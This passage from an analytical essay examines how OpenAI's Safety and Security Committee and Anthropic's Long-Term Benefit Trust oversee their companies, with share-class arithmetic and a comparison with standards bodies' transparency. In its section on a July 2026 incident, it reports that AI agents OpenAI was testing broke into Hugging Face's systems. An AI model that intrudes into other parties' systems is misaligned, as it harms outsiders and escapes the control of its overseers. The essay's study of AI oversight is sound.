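Investors also influenced OpenAI's next structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit. It completed the change in October 2025, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

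The foundation's economic stake in the company was initially about 26%, worth about $130 billion. In its first tax filing since the change, the foundation valued its holdings at roughly $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

The foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or creates new stock that can vote on directors.

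Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign group worries that investors could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be difficult. Suppose each share carries one vote. At the restructuring, shareholders other than the foundation held about 74%, so roughly nine-tenths of their votes would have been needed to remove a director. Microsoft held about 27%, so the remaining investors could not have removed anybody without its help, and they could not have chosen the replacement either.

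A more serious weakness is that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. In a vote to remove that board, most of the foundation's directors would be voting on their own seats.

### What the mission-only rule leaves out

On safety and security, the company's charter replaces the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation with a single test, the mission.

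The rule effectively excludes openly commercial arguments, but it still lets directors consider money as a means to the mission. A director could not properly vote to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost the company $2 billion. However, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all subjects, benefits all of humanity. Another director might sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that it needs the $2 billion to do so.

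The scope of "safety and security" is also unclear. The memorandum covers all decisions by members of the SSC in that role, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term. The group regrets that the rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily diverge from the public's.

### What the SSC can stop

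The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board. In September 2024, OpenAI gave it the authority to delay launches; its members then were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, as Peters reported for The Verge. The 2025 agreements preserved that authority and made it harder to take away, because the foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change.

The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. In the earlier hacking example, the company with the 40% limit followed its own policy when it released its model, but a committee with the SSC's powers could still have stopped the release.

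Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by SecurityWeek, that the committee's remit ranges from catastrophic weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health. It also covers the company's safety practices during development. Under the memorandum, a contract will give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Outsiders can't tell what that practice was, because the board resolution setting out the committee's authority is unpublished.

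The committee's power to order a halt is clearest for releases. The contract's definition of a safety action determines whether the committee must approve an experiment on an unreleased model or the restart of a training run. The committee could presumably demand safeguards in either case, since the memorandum lets it require "mitigation measures", but it would have to know about the experiment.

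Kolter's rights to information have a similar gap. As chair, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information that board receives. If managers don't tell the board about a problem, he won't learn of it through these rights.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, and that these requests had delayed the model too. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

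Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a statement on a company website because he gave it under oath. It also fits the idea that a board can sustain a narrow decision more easily than the removal of a chief executive. But it came from the committee's own chair, and it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. Not For Private Gain notes the lack of detail about when and why the committee acted. Without knowing how long the delays lasted or what faults the committee wanted fixed, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a dangerous release or only gave engineers time to finish paperwork.

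The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee or it may have asked only for things they were willing to give. A better test would be a long delay to a product the company badly wanted to sell.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had compromised the systems of at least one other company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

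No release was involved, so the committee's best-known power did not directly apply. The decisions that mattered were how to test an unreleased model, how closely to watch it and whether to carry on after signs of trouble. In late June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". They paused the tests after a further problem in early July and resumed them within days. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings or asked it about resuming. If the committee knew nothing, the failure was in reporting, but if it knew and agreed, the failure was in its judgement, which would need a different remedy.

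In OpenAI's account, the committee appears after the incident became public. OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI's statements show that managers informed the committee afterwards, but they don't mention anything the committee required managers to do.

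In August OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article based on TechCrunch's reporting, the SSC has the final say on such releases, so it presumably allowed this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then.

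OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, "at a real competitive cost". That shows more restraint than a short launch delay, and it is good evidence that OpenAI can stop. But the company writes that "we" paused, which could mean the managers, the board or the SSC, so the pause is weak evidence that its overseers made it stop.

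California's attorney general sued both the company and the foundation over the incident in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that it had published its own report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and faced a problem common to every major AI lab. OpenAI did not explain in its reply what the SSC did.

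### Who works for the committee?

About 200 company employees work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter's testimony as reported by Lopatto and Field. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

The foundation announced its first full-time appointments in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, a chief financial officer and a director of operations. The AI resilience programme, under the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes work on making models safer. But funding safety research is different from checking whether OpenAI's managers have told the committee everything.

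Taylor partly answered this criticism at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety". This may be an ordinary division of labour, since board committees don't do the work they oversee. A company's audit committee doesn't keep the accounts, but it has outside auditors who report to it, and it is not clear who does this for the SSC.

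The SSC could probably get help if it insisted. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, treats this as a duty to staff the SSC properly. That reading goes a little far, because the clause doesn't mention the SSC. But if the SSC lacks staff, the foundation's directors can't simply blame the company, because they can ask for more and most of them are also directors of the company.

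Changes inside the company may have made independent help more valuable. In May, Kolter named the preparedness team among OpenAI's safety groups and said it dealt with the Preparedness Framework. By mid-August, OpenAI had dissolved the team and given its duties to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* places the dissolution right before the Hugging Face incident, while the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places it afterwards. Reassigning the work doesn't necessarily weaken it, but part-time directors who had learned which team to question would have had to find out who now did the work.

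The framework was also out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. It had not yet added them when it judged that Astra might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. In the meantime, the committee had to judge the company's safeguards without a written standard for the most dangerous class of model.

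### The second foundation-only director

OpenAI met its deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. The memorandum allowed one year from the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks early.

The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this might have required someone already on both boards in 2025 to give up the company seat. Christiano was a newcomer, so no director gave up a seat. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum but accepts that it satisfied the requirement.

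Christiano also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). While working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This background makes him unusually able to tell when a technical briefing leaves something out.

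In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he cautioned that these numbers were subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A company that wanted a docile committee would probably not have chosen him. But he is only one member, and if the committee's earlier members have all stayed, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

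### Boards under a founder's control

Altman returned in 2023 without having the votes to reinstate himself, a power that founders do have at Google, Meta and SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. The founders' shares at both companies carry ten votes each. Elon Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI.

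The directors of these companies have much the same formal powers as any others. They can question managers, set up a safety committee and refuse to approve a release. At Meta, they could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shares to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX. But Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of its controlling founders, so the board could dismiss him and the decision would stand unless Page and Brin objected.

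The law places some limits on a controlling founder. Courts look closely at deals in which a controlling shareholder could gain at other shareholders' expense, and directors must monitor whether the company obeys the law. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit about its antitrust troubles by creating a board committee on risk and compliance and spending $500 million on compliance over ten years. But releasing a risky AI model is not usually a deal between the company and its founder. If the release were legal and the founder wanted it, directors who disagreed could argue against it, resign and explain why, or vote no, though the founder could then replace them.

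## How does a trust control an AI company, and what can Anthropic's trust do?

Founders who control a company's votes can replace directors who oppose them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, but they can't use it to elect or remove those directors.

The trustees' control is indirect. Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that breaks into computer networks in 30% of attempts, and the trustees think this is reckless. They can't veto the release. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit notes in its account of the prospectus. They can offer advice and talk to the directors they chose. If those directors won't act, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who can vote to delay the release or dismiss Amodei.

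Replacing directors takes time. The trustees would have to find people willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute, and the company might release the model before the new directors had read the test results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt itself, which is much quicker. The trust's power is probably most effective before a dispute begins, because the trust chooses directors and they know it can replace them.

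In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the trust would mostly deal with extreme events. The IPO prospectus is firmer and explicitly denies the trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

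### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company worked with outside lawyers to redesign the committee. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the new trust.

The trust's share of the board grew in steps, from one director out of five to two and then three. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch's 2024 essay on the charter, quotes the clause that set the timing of the last step. It was due on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company met the fundraising condition first. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading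 of the prospectus.

Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the trust's control of the board. It wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure, and it thought a young company works best with simple governance, while a mature one affects more people and needs more checks. The second reason would apply to almost any start-up. The phase-in meant that the founders made the company's early decisions, including its choice of investors, before the trust had a majority.

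The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects the directors for four of them. In September 2026 Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This did not reduce the trustees' power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class, however many shares it contains.

### What the trustees can find out

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues, who helped design it, mention two grounds on which the company may refuse: to protect confidential customer information, and to avoid expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the trust.

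This is a broad right, and "resources" could presumably include expert help. The exception for customers might matter if a danger arose from one large customer's use of a model. A more ordinary problem is that the trustees have to know what to ask for. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they often attend board meetings. They may therefore hear about problems when the directors do, but they also depend on what managers tell the board.

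loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reports that under the September 2026 charter the company must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. An ordinary release probably doesn't count as a transfer, because Anthropic keeps the model and sells access to it over the internet.

Notice is useful only if the trustees have time to respond. An older charter gave them five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the votes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that a 2% threshold might have been better than 50%, though it expresses uncertainty about how much that would burden the company. Five days is enough time to object and perhaps to elect a director the trustees already have in mind, but hardly enough to begin searching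 for one.

### Four seats, one of them empty

On 7 October 2026, loops counted six directors in Anthropic's seven board seats. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

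The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Amodei, an extra vote to break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, he would have decided. He would have lost the extra vote on any matter in which he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal, but a tied vote to dismiss him would still have failed.

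The trust had the right to a majority on the board, and the trustees could have secured it at any time by electing a fourth director. They left the seat empty for more than four months, in a year when Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale in history. They may have been looking for the right person.

Anthropic's listing in November changed who elects the other directors. The founders and the public shareholders now vote on the two Amodeis and a third director. Anthropic had not named the third director when The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described the plan in September. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so the tie-break may have changed too.

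Even when the board is full, the trust's directors have only a four-to-three majority, so management wins if one of them sides with it. Directors are free to do this because they owe their duties to the company and the trustees can't tell them how to vote. The trustees can only replace a director afterwards.

### Who are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but don't need their agreement. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether each should continue.

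Four of the trust's five seats were filled by late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October.

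Shah is the only original trustee left. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024. The trust took a long time to replace them, and ailabwatch complained later in 2024 that it had replaced neither. The trust was short of members again in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had joined in January, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Only three trustees remained to oversee a company preparing to go public. His move also bears on how independent the trustees are, as does their pay, which Weinberg and Pau put at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, without shares.

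Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt releases, spent his career on making AI safe, and none of the current trustees did. thezvi concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be fine for choosing directors, since trustees have to judge people more often than models. It is a bigger drawback when they use their newer power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because they have to recognise which reports need one.

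### The share classes at the listing

Anthropic went public with five classes of common stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, and never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
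| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

The Class F share's votes adjust so that it always carries 50.1% of the vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Anthropic can therefore sell as many new Class A shares as it likes without reducing the founders' voting power. The founders need this protection because each owns little of the company. Weinberg and Pau put Dario Amodei's stake at roughly 2%.

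If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Public shareholders could decide an issue if, for example, one founder had left and the other six were divided equally.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuses it from some requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic has this exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of company insiders, but its power has allowed one of them to help nominate directors. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent, since its members are Narasimhan and Liddell.

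### If Class F or Class T disappears

The founders' Class F share can expire. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it.

The trust would keep its majority, and Class A holders would elect the remaining directors. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. At that point the trust would be the most powerful body in Anthropic's governance. thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

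Class T has no expiry date. KSL reports that if it passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But that purpose leaves directors wide discretion, so a new holder could achieve a lot just by choosing different directors.

If Class T disappeared altogether, the founders would probably gain most, because their share would then presumably decide the election of the whole board.

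### Can shareholders override the trust?

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes this power as a "failsafe", with a threshold that rises as the trust gains power. Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

The announcement gave no figure, but Anthropic's March 2025 charter set the threshold at 85% of the voting stock. The charter also allowed an alternative, which required agreement from the holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. That alternative can't work as written in a company whose five classes are all common stock.

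Suppose the 85% threshold still applies and the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. All the other shareholders together have 49.9%, so they can't override the trust without the founders. To override it, the founders would need another 34.9 points, which is about 70% of the Class A vote.

The founders own some of those shares. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them at the end of September, including some options. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth. Their shares would supply about five of the 34.9 points, and they would need around two-thirds of the remaining Class A votes to supply the rest. Because the threshold is a share of all voting stock, not voting would have the same effect as voting no.

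Neither assumption is secure. The 85% figure comes from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced, and loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that lets shareholders override the trust. That version allows Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agrees. loops infers that the override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. That is hard to reconcile with what Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023, that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts all used the same amendment procedures. Anthropic may have changed the design since.

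The other assumption looks even weaker, because a vote to override the trust may be open to a different set of voters. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus gives Class F 50.1% of the vote on matters "submitted to stockholders generally". thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, with employees voting through Class E. Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

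If that reading is right, the 34.9 points don't matter, and the founders would need support from their own employees instead of outside investors. Morley and colleagues justified the kill switch as protection for stockholders against the trustees, but if founders and staff controlled it, it would protect the company's insiders, whom the trust is supposed to check. However, employees who have promised their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a higher share price than an investment fund does.

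An older safeguard may also still apply. ailabwatch found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two could block a change. But the rule covered only the charter, and the override may be set out elsewhere.

### What has the trust done?

The trust has used its main power, which is to choose directors. Its choices include Kreps, Hastings and, in April 2026, Narasimhan. Anthropic didn't say who chose Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust did. All four are experienced executives or officials whom many large companies would welcome as directors, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

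The trust also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society, according to CNA. This advice is hard to assess from outside. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and cites this in its prospectus as an example of holding back for safety. The restriction alone doesn't show whether the trustees recommended it, supported what managers already planned, or had little to do with it.

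In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November cited the decision as evidence against the company. The trust's Class T shares gave it no formal veto over the decision, but it could later have replaced the directors it had elected. Hastings kept his seat, and Kreps, the only one of those directors known to have left, resigned. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have thought it didn't justify a conflict with the company.

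The revised policy gave the trust a right to approve, alongside the board, some decisions to go ahead. The trust's share doesn't carry this right, which is closer to a veto than anything in the charter. But the right is part of a company policy, and Anthropic can rewrite its policies, as it did in February.

Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is costly for a company with roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, by thezvi's count. It also went further than Anthropic's prospectus, which thezvi reads as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. His announcement is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but the trust matters most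 when they are unwilling to.

When Zachary Robinson, an original trustee, left, he said in a statement on Anthropic's website that he was impressed by how well the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. Robinson had better access to the company than any outside critic, but people rarely criticize a company in a farewell statement that it publishes.

### An experiment without a stated test

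Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the start and said it was not ready to offer it as a model for others. Its designers chose the rising supermajority as a compromise. They wanted to keep stockholders from easily undoing the trust, since it would then fail exactly when a lot of money was at stake, but a design mistake or a bad group of trustees might be permanent if nobody could undo it.

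That is a sensible reason for having an override, but the 2023 announcement doesn't specify what result would count as failure. A trust that never removes a director might be working well, because the directors anticipate the trustees' wishes, or it might be doing nothing. Without a test set in advance, Anthropic and its critics can each interpret the same record to fit their own view.

The best-known sceptical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, asks who owns the voting shares and could therefore override the trust. In response, one reader suggests that the trust might exist to give the company's leaders more freedom by protecting them from shareholders' claims. Another replies that public benefit corporation status already does this. That is legally correct, but the trust adds practical protection because shareholders can't vote out the directors it chooses.

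After reading the charter, ailabwatch found no obvious trap and called the "absence of badness" a small positive sign, but said the main concerns remained. The listing has partly resolved the question about voting shares, since Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock and public investors can't outvote the founders. The sceptics' worry now applies mainly to the founders and employees.

### Lessons from older companies

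Trusts and foundations controlled large companies long before Anthropic existed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate maker Hershey. Their experience is encouraging up to a point, because it shows that a company can attract outside investors while an organization with a mission controls it.

But Fried and Reiter of Harvard argue that these two owners have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch and Patagonia, but those companies avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors. Anthropic's trustees may one day have to approve of directors who give up an enormous profit because a model is dangerous. Comparing the profits or survival of foundation-owned companies with those of other firms can't settle whether the trustees would do that. Such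 comparisons also suffer from selection bias, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already stable and successful.

Fried and Reiter find only one earlier company with the same built-in conflict, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance.

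Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision led to boycotts, divestment by several US states and years of litigation, and it hurt investors as Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It also brought about the opposite of what the directors wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

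Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors nearly destroyed the company and Altman ended up back in charge. Most critics fear that overseers with a mission will do too little, because the company needs money, partners and contented staff. Fried and Reiter add that overseers who answer to nobody may do too much. On this view, Anthropic's kill switch is an advantage for investors, and Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic the better model. They accept that the switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

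Two cases are a small basis for a general rule, and the OpenAI case fits it imperfectly, since OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to a safety dispute. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper was written in May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its founders' and employees' shares, so its description of investors holding the kill switch may be out of date.

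The powers of Ben & Jerry's directors looked effective for two decades because outsiders saw no serious test of them. When a test came, Unilever's control of operations mattered more than the directors' right to protect the mission. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger formal position because they choose most of the board that supervises operations, but they too would need managers and staff to carry out an unwelcome decision.

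## What can outsiders see of each?

Directors and trustees can ask a company for its records. Everyone else has to judge an overseer by what it publishes, or by what a court or regulator makes it publish.

A useful record would show who took part, what evidence they had, and what they decided and why. It would also include the text of the rule they wrote or of the document that sets out their powers. The table applies these criteria to the European committee JTC 21, OpenAI's board and safety committee, and Anthropic's trust. It also includes the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that does nearly all its work in public.

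| Body | Who takes part | Evidence | Decisions and reasons | Governing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | National bodies are public, experts' employers are not | Working papers are confidential | Enquiry draft and final text are public, minutes are not | Procedures are free, standards are on sale |
| IETF | Names are public, employers are self-declared | Drafts and discussions are online | Objections and the replies to them are online | Procedures and standards are free |
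| OpenAI's board and Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Members' names are public | Briefings to the committee are private | Two delays are known, but not the reasons | Memorandum and charter are public, the resolution on the SSC's authority is not |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees' names are public | Briefings to the trustees are private | Choices of director are mostly known, reasons and advice are not | Charter is public, and so is the trust agreement since October 2026 |

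The membership of OpenAI's SSC is public, but few people outside JTC 21 can find out who employs its experts. JTC 21 does eventually produce a text that people can examine, whereas a company committee may let a model go ahead without leaving any public trace.

### Tracing a change in a standard

After the public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act, the working group seems to have added a reference to high-risk systems to the standard's scope. Outsiders can see the change by comparing the published descriptions, but they can't find out who asked for it, who that person works for, or what argument persuaded the working group.

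The IETF makes it easy for outsiders to trace how a standard was written. Its groups argue on mailing lists with public archives, old versions of their drafts stay online, and the finished standards are free. In 2025 it set up a group to write a standard way for websites to signal whether AI developers may use their content. Anyone can look up when a sentence first appeared in that group's draft and read the discussion around it.

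The IETF's public record has gaps. Nobody checks the employer a participant lists, and consultants don't have to name their clients. Participants also settle some matters in corridors and private calls. The archive is so long that it is most useful to people whose employers pay them to read it.

### The complaint about JTC 21

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, asked the European Commission for similar information about JTC 21. It requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission answered in August that the department in charge held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who sent the Commission a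 list of questions in September.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission's answer about affiliations is believable, but its answer about minutes is weaker. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and five people from the unit that supervises the AI Act could log in to the committee's folders. These officials could apparently read papers that the Commission says it doesn't hold, and the public has a right of access only to documents it holds.

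Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with affiliations published and consultants required to name their clients. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would shut out companies that build AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good argument against excluding people with conflicts, but publishing an expert's employer excludes nobody. The Commission also said that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. That concern is more serious for drafts, which become products for sale, than for a list of names.

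The Commission cited a 2025 survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on the same password-protected platform. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies.

CEN and CENELEC publish more about AI than about most subjects. JTC 21 has a website and helps produce a free newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers at the time of the reply. Anyone may comment at the public enquiry. In 2026 the Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but her requests do not bind the Commission.

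### Free access, once the text is final

Outsiders have a stronger claim to see the finished standard, because of a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 5 March 2024. The Commission had refused to give copies of harmonised standards on toy safety to Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two nonprofits that campaign for public access to information. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested.

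The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal, because they have no legal effect before then. It says the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it wrote this, but it has since cited EN 18286, so on its own reading anyone can now ask it for that text.

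The right to request a document helps a small company or a job applicant who wants to know what the rules require. But requesting a document is less convenient than downloading it for free, and outsiders can do so only after the committee has finished debating it. The Commission's reading also leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard companies use to certify their AI governance, because the Commission has not cited it under the Act.

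### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's formal arrangements are fairly easy to study. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the company to restructure, and the documents containing them are public.

The board resolution and contract language that would show how far the SSC's authority extends are still private. The company's directors also decide whether an outside interest compromises a colleague's independence. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to disclose the standard they use and which directors meet it.

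The public knows even less about how the committee uses its powers. The two delays it formally requested remain unexplained, and the public knows about them only because the committee's chair had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI has released far more detail about how its software behaved than about how its overseers did. This is especially clear in the Hugging Face incident. The public knows that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but not whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs beforehand.

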